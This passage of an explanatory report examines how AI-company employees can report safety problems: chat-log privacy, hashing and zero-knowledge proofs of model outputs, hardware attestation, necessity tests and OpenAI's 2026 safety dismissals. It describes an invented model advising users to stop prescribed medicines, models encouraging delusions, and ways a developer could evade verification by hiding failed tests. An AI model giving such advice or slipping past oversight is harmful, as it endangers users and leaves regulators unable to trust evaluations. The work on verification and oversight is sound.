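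ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that another judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists three safeguards Wang had relied on: the number of logs was reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, the logs were de-identified, and a court order restricted how the parties could use them. She also thought that conversations without any of the publishers' text could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, from before it had installed a filter against reproducing articles.

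De-identification was the most disputed safeguard. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* scorns the idea that anonymizing chats can keep them private, and an earlier case supports that view. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, and a long chat can reveal far more than a list of searches.

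Removing too much is also a problem. In January, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In a July motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that the company had made the logs "unusable" and had skewed the sample by deleting or compressing billions of conversations and substituting others for millions the plaintiffs had requested. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order for the 20 million logs.

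The order gives little support to an employee who wants to copy logs in bulk. A court can limit who reads the material and punish anyone who misuses it, but an employee can only ask the recipient to be careful. OpenAI also had engineers to process the sample, and the two sides still argued over the result for months. The order is more useful to a whistleblower for showing that a sample can support a claim about how often something happens, provided that nobody chose it to favour one side.

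### Four ways to report the same harm

The employee who knows about Norvane's failed evaluation needs no user records, because the company tested Heron 3 before releasing it. Suppose that Norvane later releases the model as a chatbot and announces that it never tells people to stop taking prescribed medicines. An internal review finds that it does. A member of the review team could report this in four ways:

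| Option | What the regulator would receive | What it could show | Who might be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts** | "In a random sample of 2,000 conversations about prescribed medicines, Heron told 140 users to stop taking one without asking a doctor." | How often it happened | Almost nobody |
| **Paraphrase** | "A user with a long-term illness mentioned side effects. Heron advised stopping the medicine that day. The user later reported a hospital stay." | How the advice may have caused harm | The user, if the story is unusual |
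| **Redacted excerpt** | Heron's answer: "You can stop taking [medicine] today. There is no need to ask your doctor." | The model's exact words | The user, if the employee misses an identifying detail |
| **Full log** | The whole conversation, in which the user also discusses a divorce and names two children | The full context of the advice | The user, the children and anyone else mentioned |

The count is probably enough to open an inquiry. It is 7 percent of a random sample of 2,000 conversations, so the true rate is likely between 6 and 8 percent. Norvane could hardly dismiss that as a few strange cases. The employee should also explain how the team chose the sample.

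A paraphrase helps a regulator understand the harm, but the regulator has to rely on the employee's honesty and judgment. The employee can make users harder to identify by writing "a long-term illness" instead of naming a rare one.

An excerpt is worth adding if Norvane is likely to argue that the reviewers misread the answers. It can usually leave out the user's words, because the allegation is about what Heron said. But Heron's advice would be harmless if the user had already said that their doctor wanted them to stop, so the employee should briefly describe the question. HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, most dates more specific than a year, and places smaller than a state. The list is a good checklist even where HIPAA doesn't apply.

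Full logs are hard to justify at this stage. They matter most when the harm builds up over a long conversation, as when a model gradually encourages a delusion. Even then, the best source may be the user, who can choose to give the regulator their own chat. The employee should not search Norvane's records for users to contact, but the regulator could approach people who have already complained.

As in the tip about the failed evaluation, the employee should say when Norvane will delete the records. A prompt request to preserve them is usually better than having an employee keep 140 people's medical conversations on a personal laptop.

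## Can cryptographic proofs replace handing over models and files?

An employee who leaves the evaluation report on the company's servers takes less legal risk, but someone could edit it before investigators arrive. The employee can guard against this without help by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which takes seconds. Newer cryptographic methods can also prove what a model answered without revealing its weights, but they need far more computing power and, in practice, the company's cooperation.

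### Fingerprinting a report

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line message or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Ulbricht (2022), writing about storing evidence of human rights abuses, calls a hash a "digital fingerprint". Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably don't change this, because the companies said the newer US standards were unaffected, and one of those can use SHA-256.

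The employee in the invented case could use one to fix the contents of Norvane's report EV-0417:

1. They generate a long random string, known as a salt, and store it somewhere safe.
2. They join the salt to the report and compute the hash of the two together.
3. They send the hash to the regulator with the tip, but keep the salt secret.
4. Once the regulator has obtained the report from Norvane, the employee hands over the salt. The regulator joins it to Norvane's copy, computes the hash again and compares the two results.

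CommitProof, an online service, uses the same check for short texts and records the hashes on a public blockchain to establish their dates. The employee doesn't need a blockchain, because the regulator's records show when the tip arrived.

If the hashes match, Norvane's file is identical to the one the employee used. A match also supports the employee's claim to have seen the report, since nobody can compute the hash without the file.

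A mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving a document again can change its hash by altering hidden data, such as the date of the last edit, even if the text stays the same. The employee should therefore hash a final PDF rather than a shared online document, and tell the regulator exactly which file they used. The hash also can't show what changed, so investigators would still need the edit history.

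Without the salt, anyone who saw the hash could identify a file that is easy to guess. If the file contained only the model's name and a whole-number score out of 100, they could hash all 101 possible files and find the match. Nobody could guess a forty-page report, but Norvane could hash every file on its servers, find the match and check who had opened it. Larraia and Vaughan (2023) point out that if an unsalted hash is on a public blockchain and the file leaks, anyone can confirm that the leaked copy is authentic. None of these checks works on a salted hash unless the person checking has the salt, so if the employee loses it, the regulator can't make the comparison either.

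A court would have little reason to treat a salted hash as an unnecessary disclosure, because a rival can't learn anything from it. The employee still has to compute the hash where the file is stored, and a company that monitors its computers might notice.

Sometimes the company has already computed a hash. Git, the most common system for managing code, identifies each saved version by a hash. Companies also often record hashes of large model files to detect copying errors. If the evaluation log includes one for Heron 3, the employee can write it down to identify the exact model that failed, without opening the weights.

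### What a matching hash leaves open

A person can hash a forged report as easily as a real one. OriginStamp, which sells blockchain timestamps, warns that a timestamp shows only that a file existed in a certain state at a certain time, not that its contents are accurate. If Norvane produced a different report and accused the employee of hashing a fake, the hash alone could not settle the dispute. A digital signature from Norvane's own systems would connect the file to the company, but few internal reports are likely to have one.

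A hash is also useless if the company deletes the report, because nobody can reconstruct a file from 64 characters. An employee who expects the company to delete the report therefore has a better reason to copy it than one who expects the company to edit it.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For an AI company, the statement might be that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, and the secret would be the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps, which go roughly as follows:

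1. The company commits to the weights. In many systems, it divides an encoded version of them into pieces and hashes the pieces together in a tree until one short hash remains. It publishes that hash and can't change the weights afterwards without detection.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations as arithmetic on whole numbers.
3. It runs the model and records every intermediate value, which can take up far more space than the model.
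4. It proves that all these values follow from the committed weights and the prompt.
5. Anyone with the published hash, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check the result.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums, and many systems prove these with a method called sumcheck. In a toy example, the company claims that the formula 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The checker could add up the four values (0, 1, 2 and 6), but a real sum might have a billion terms. Instead, they do this:

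- The company adds up the formula over y only and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
- The checker picks a random value, say x = 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The company now has to show that the original formula, with x = 5, adds up to 36 over y.
- The company sends 10 + 16y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
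- The checker picks y = 4, for which 10 + 16y is 74, and compares this with the original formula at x = 5 and y = 4. That is also 74, so the checker accepts the claim.

If the company had falsely claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a different first formula, such as 8x + 1, which matches the true one only at x = 0. Unless the checker happened to pick 0, the company would then have another false claim to defend, and the last comparison would almost certainly expose it. Real systems choose from so many numbers that a false claim is very unlikely to survive by chance. Checking four terms took two rounds, and checking a billion would take about thirty.

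For the last comparison, the company reveals a single value calculated from the committed weights, and a zero-knowledge system uses random numbers to hide even that value. For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the company uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Most systems also replace the checker's random choices with hashes of everything the company has sent so far, so the company can produce the whole proof alone.

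A company can prove an evaluation score by proving that its model produced each answer in the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined such proofs to show that a private model reached a stated score on public questions. The method suits multiple-choice tests because the proof can include the marking. But Norvane's biological test has secret questions, and two biologists graded the answers. A proof could show that Heron 3 produced those answers, but not that the biologists graded them correctly.

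### What the newest systems can do

These proofs were impractically slow until recently. Proving one token from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 3,600 seconds three years ago and now takes 1.5 seconds, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Qu, Sun and colleagues also worked with a model of that size in *zkGPT*, a system presented at a security conference in 2025.

The older zkLLM system handles models with billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Its figures below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Attestable, a start-up, come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, produced proofs for answers from a model with 32 billion parameters.

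Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with a much larger model. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

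| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| **Attestable** | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| **Sable** | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |
| **FlashProve** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds |

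The systems differ in hardware and in what they prove, so the table does not rank them. Attestable had not named its proof system by August 2026, and outsiders could not rerun its tests. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. He also notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks the whole reply by a looser standard, but FlashProve can't show that a company chose randomly among likely words, as most chatbots do.

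FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model. That would be a great deal of computing for every customer's conversation, but not for one important test. Norvane's test had 120 questions and was run five times, giving 600 answers. If Heron 3 were similar to Maverick and each question and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove all 600 in about an hour and a half.

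Most of these systems prove the output of a slightly altered version of the original model. AI chips normally use rounded decimal numbers, and tiny differences in rounding can change a model's answer. A proof needs calculations that always give the same result, so the company converts the model to whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86 percent of the time. But on two newer models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by less than two percentage points. A change that small would hardly matter for Heron 3, which scored 74 percent against a limit of 60, but it could matter for a model that scored 59.

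Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a fundamental flaw, because the proof concerns a substitute for the model that customers use. Song's alternative leaves the model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations. This method took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With its default settings, it would accept a proof from a company that had skipped just under half of the work.

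*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a spot check that needs even less computation and takes milliseconds. But its proofs include some of the weights, so a company with a secret model would probably refuse to use it.

### Hardware attestation

Special chips can provide a similar assurance with much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software running there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. This process, called hardware attestation, lets an outsider check which program ran.

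*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI safety tests. The developer checks the chip's signature, encrypts the model so that only the protected environment can open it, and loads it there. The test program then runs on the model and releases one overall result. This keeps the weights hidden from the regulator and can also keep the test questions hidden from the developer.

This technology is closer to everyday use than zero-knowledge proofs are. Microsoft already offers a service that runs a language model in a protected environment and lets customers verify which versions of the model and its instructions are approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

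But a regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection its H100 chips offer. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for most customers, because the company under suspicion may own the chips and keep them on its premises. The regulator could reduce the risk by running the test in a data centre that the company does not control.

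### Why the employee can't produce the proof

A person can prove what Heron 3 answered only by running it, which requires the weights and powerful hardware. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a 14-second proof on a laptop, but for a model with only 250,000 parameters. Maverick has 1.6 million times as many, and FlashProve needs a data-centre GPU and about 290 GB of memory for a model that size. The employee would have to use Norvane's machines, where someone would probably notice, or copy the weights, which the proof was meant to avoid.

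Norvane could choose what to prove. It might give Heron 3 an easier test in May, prove that the model scored 40 percent, and never mention EV-0417. The announcement that Heron 3 had passed every evaluation would still be false, even though the proof was valid.

The test might also be poor. If Norvane used prompts that failed to draw out the model's knowledge, it could prove that the model scored low even though the score greatly understated the danger. And no proof about the model's answers can show what managers knew when they approved the announcement.

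A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one customers use. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator currently has no way to confirm this. FlashProve could help if the company used the same commitment for the test and for its replies to customers. Even then, Song notes that a proof from his own system shows that the company has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine produced the reply.

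Investigators would also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team used a computer to check the mathematics behind FlashProve but does not guarantee that the published paper, the checked version and the working program all match. If a company challenged a proof in court, both sides might have to hire cryptographers.

### What a regulator could require

A regulator could prevent some of these problems by setting rules before a test begins. It could require the developer to commit to the weights, the questions and the passing score, and to report every run, including failures. With FlashProve, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The regulator could later ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies to customers, to check that they came from the tested model. Razzaq lists enforcing the use of approved models among Anthropic's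 suggested applications.

The regulator could also choose the questions after the developer has committed to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model performs as well as its developer claims on inputs chosen by an auditor. The estimated proving times reach about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, so a complete audit could take longer.

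Even with these rules, a developer could run a test on machines it had not declared and report only the good results. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that proofs meant to enforce a pause on AI training would also need separate measures to account for undeclared computing. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so undeclared tests would be easier to hide.

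According to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), no lab planned to deploy FlashProve as of early November 2026. But a regulator could require labs to register salted hashes of every model version and evaluation report without waiting for FlashProve. If Norvane had registered these in April, investigators could check that the model it gave them for a supervised test was the one that had failed. The employee would only need to identify the right entry in the register.

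## Do necessity tests deter people from reporting?

Hashes and proofs can reduce how much an employee has to hand over, but under a necessity test, the employee must still judge how much is enough before reporting. A court may review that judgment years later. Raphaël Halet waited eleven years for a final ruling on sixteen documents, and Ivonne Saavedra faced criminal charges over files she took for her own lawsuit.

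The argument that necessity tests deter reporting is mainly that employees bear the risk of misjudging how much to send, while the public gets most of the benefit from a good report. An employee who sends too little may suffer retaliation for a tip that nobody investigates, and one who sends too much may lose legal protection and a career, or even go to prison. The safest choice is therefore often to say nothing.

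Necessity tests may deter people from reporting, but only if employees know about the tests and worry about them. Many people who keep quiet probably never ask which files a court would consider necessary, because they expect their employer to punish any report.

### Fear of retaliation and fear of taking too much

The evidence on retaliation is fairly strong. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

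Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator after their states raised unemployment benefits, which reduced the cost of losing a job. This is decent evidence that fear of dismissal keeps some people from reporting, but it has little bearing on the copying of documents, since a worker can report an unguarded machine without copying anything.

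A study of nondisclosure agreements is more relevant to the fear of revealing too much. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr examined laws in three states, including California, that stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct. Employees there then posted more negative reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor. The agreements had apparently kept some people quiet, though posting an anonymous review is much less risky than sending a regulator an internal file.

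In a 2020 laboratory experiment, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider compared two kinds of legal protection, one based on what the whistleblower believed and a stricter one based on the facts. The belief-based rule led to more reports, both true and false, and the false ones made the participants who played prosecutors less willing to investigate. The stricter rule reduced this problem. But both rules concerned whether wrongdoing had occurred, not how much evidence a person could hand over. A generous rule on quantity would not encourage false allegations in the same way, and its main drawback would be that people could hand over unnecessary files.

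None of these four studies varied how much material the law allowed people to disclose, so they can't show whether a necessity test deters anyone from reporting. Researchers could test this by giving employees of AI companies the same hypothetical case, randomly assigning them different disclosure rules, and asking whether they would report it and which files they would attach.

The public evidence about AI employees comes mostly from open letters and individual disputes. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Many of them were evidently willing to annoy their employers. But signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues doesn't involve taking documents, so it is weak evidence of whether the same people would copy an evaluation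 report.

### The 2024 exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

Under the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024, people risked penalties for speaking, whatever evidence they had. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and kept his freedom to criticize the company, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter, called "Right to Warn", asked AI companies to commit to four principles, as VentureBeat reported:

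- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- a culture that allows open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories also accepted that people who report risks should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They asked for more recipients and less punishment, and did not object to the idea of a necessity test.

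Platformer criticized the signatories for giving few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. The signatories may have been afraid of the agreements, or they may have had general worries and few specific incidents to report. Outsiders can't tell which from the letter, so deterrence is hard to measure.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of misbehavior. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which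 are structured arguments that a system is safe.

The dispute seems to have started on 1 September, when The Information reported security concerns about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to trace it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relied on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The company's security team reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the attack alongside METR. Some of the chats reportedly used disappearing messages.

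Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so using it doesn't prove a leak. But it can look like concealment, and it deletes the record an employee would need to show they had been careful.

OpenAI said on the day of the dismissals that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rules involved. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned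 the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
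| **Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| **Wang** | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had done wrong. Wang acknowledged clicking on a sensitive email but said it was an accident and that she reported it to the executive within minutes. Her account should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department probably left records.

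On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking the story about Astra and said it had undermined their work. They also wrote that Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", but made this claim only about his work with other companies.

If the claim is true, Balesni thought about what his recipients needed, much as a necessity test would require. But even if he acted in good faith, he and OpenAI could still disagree about which details were sensitive. OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024 for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later said that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before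 sharing it, but that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI dismissed the three in October, and Korbak was METR's contact. The accounts of the phone checks and the Signal chats come from press reports. The two sides dispute whether anyone shared confidential information without permission and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals, and neither has proved its account. METR declined to comment to NPR.

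The timing made many people suspicious. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The promise and the dismissals are compatible if the employees shared more than OpenAI had approved, but OpenAI has not said what it had approved.

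### The House letter and the effect on colleagues

In August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures, and he found both replies inadequate, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is a political description, not a legal finding.

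The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot compel a company to reply. By early December, no answer from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers appeared to be public.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." No published survey of OpenAI's staff shows who is right. But employees respond to what they believe about the dismissals, even if those beliefs are mistaken. OpenAI may have strong evidence of a serious leak and good reasons to keep it private, but colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same.

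The case is weak evidence about necessity tests because OpenAI applied its own confidentiality policies, not a legal test of whether a disclosure was needed to reveal wrongdoing. But it shows that unclear limits on sharing can frighten people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders.

### When the recipient is an outside evaluator

Current American whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee who gives confidential information to a private evaluator. Federal trade secret immunity does not cover the disclosure, because an evaluator is not a permitted recipient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quoted, knew of no law that would protect disclosures to outside safety organizations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said that the lack of legal protection did not settle whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three employees.

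An employee in this position might have four other arguments:

- **Permission:** if the employer authorized the sharing, it did not breach a confidentiality agreement. This could defeat a lawsuit over the information, but it might not save the employee's job, because most American employers can dismiss people without a good reason as long as the reason is not illegal.
- **An earlier internal report:** an employee may have warned a manager about a danger or violation covered by California law. If the warning contributed to the dismissal, the employee could have a claim even though they had also spoken to an evaluator. The company could still win by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.
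- **Labor law:** federal law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, sometimes including appeals to outsiders. Rules on how staff may raise concerns might count as working conditions, but the design of a model probably would not.
- **Legal advice:** a lawyer could hire an evaluator as a technical expert. But the trade secret immunity does not mention experts, so the lawyer would need to limit what the evaluator saw.

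The changes Gitau and colleagues proposed to the federal AI whistleblower bill would protect evaluators who report a developer. They would protect the developer's employees for confiding in an evaluator only if the disclosure also qualified as a public one.

The EU Directive lets a company appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. If an AI company appointed an evaluator to run this channel, an employee could report to the evaluator and still count as having reported internally. But a report to an evaluator the employee chose would fit poorly into the Directive's categories, because that evaluator is neither an internal channel nor a public authority, and telling it something privately does not make the information public.

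### Why keep any limit

A law that protected every disclosure to every recipient would help thieves as well as whistleblowers. An engineer who planned to take training code to a competitor could first send a copy to a regulator, then claim the whole theft was part of a report. AI companies have reason to worry about insiders. Free Press Journal reported that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

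Limiting how much whistleblowers may take can help prevent theft, but lawmakers can also do this by restricting who may receive the material and for what purpose, as they did with federal trade secret immunity. The stronger reason to limit quantity is to protect people outside the dispute, such as users whose private chats would reach a regulator.

Unlimited disclosure could also reduce what future whistleblowers know. After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussions about safety to prevent more leaks. If an AI company restricted access to its evaluation results in the same way, fewer employees would be able to notice when an announcement was false.

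A necessity test should deter some behavior, such as copying 10,000 irrelevant conversations, but it does harm when it also deters someone from sending the one report that contradicts the company. Lawmakers can try to make the rule less frightening for careful people without losing the useful deterrence.

### Comparing four remedies

Suppose the employee in the invented case wants to send ten files to a regulator: the evaluation report, two internal messages and seven transcripts. The employee thinks a court would be 95 percent likely to accept each file as necessary. If the court judged each file independently, the chance that it would accept all ten would be about 60 percent. Under a rule that removes all protection because of one unnecessary file, the employee would then have about a 40 percent chance of losing protection. The true risk would probably be somewhat lower, because a court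 that accepts one transcript is likely to accept similar ones.

With the same made-up odds, four remedies would have these effects:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief-based standard** | If it raised the odds for each file to 99 percent, all ten would pass about 90 percent of the time | A court still decides later whether the belief was reasonable |
| **List of always-permitted items** | If it covered the report and messages, all ten would pass about 70 percent of the time | A listed file could contain something dangerous |
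| **Legal advice beforehand** | If the lawyer removed four transcripts, the other six files would all pass about 74 percent of the time | The lawyer may remove something the regulator needs |
| **Excess material loses protection only for itself** | The employee would lose protection for half a file on average, not for the whole report | The employer can still act over the unprotected file |

A belief-based standard, like the one in the EU Directive, protects reasonable mistakes. It also encourages employees to write down why they included each file, since a note made at the time is better evidence than a memory years later. It reassures people less if they can't predict what a judge will consider reasonable. The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues supports caution about protecting weak allegations, but gives much less support for punishing people who send slightly more evidence than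 a true allegation needs.

A list would give employees the most certainty in advance. It could include the company's public statement, the result that contradicts it and a description of where the records are. But a fixed list can become outdated as companies change how they test models. A company could also put its test results in the same file as its most valuable methods and then object to disclosing the methods. Lawmakers should therefore always protect the listed items and let employees justify others.

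In the United States, federal trade secret immunity already covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer, so whistleblowers can get legal advice without a new law. The EU Directive goes further and requires countries to provide free and independent information and advice. But a lawyer can only estimate what a court will decide, and few lawyers are likely to know whether a transcript contains a dangerous laboratory method. Finding a suitable lawyer also takes time, which is a problem if the company is about to delete its records.

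The rule that only the excess material loses protection best prevents one small mistake from removing protection for an otherwise good report. It also addresses bulk copying, since a person who took eleven gigabytes of data would keep protection for the three relevant files but remain liable for the rest. For the rule to work, lawmakers would have to stop employers from using a trivial extra file as a pretext for dismissal, as the EU Directive partly does.

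These four changes would help someone who reports to a regulator, but they would do little for an employee in Korbak's position, because the law does not recognize a private evaluator as a recipient. Companies could reduce that uncertainty themselves. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organizations, and in a memo the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, according to NPR. A written policy could list the approved evaluators, the kinds of information staff may share without asking, and who decides on everything else. It could also say which messaging apps staff may use and how long they must keep their messages. Employees could then check a message against the policy before sending it, and OpenAI could show which rule someone had broken without revealing the information involved.
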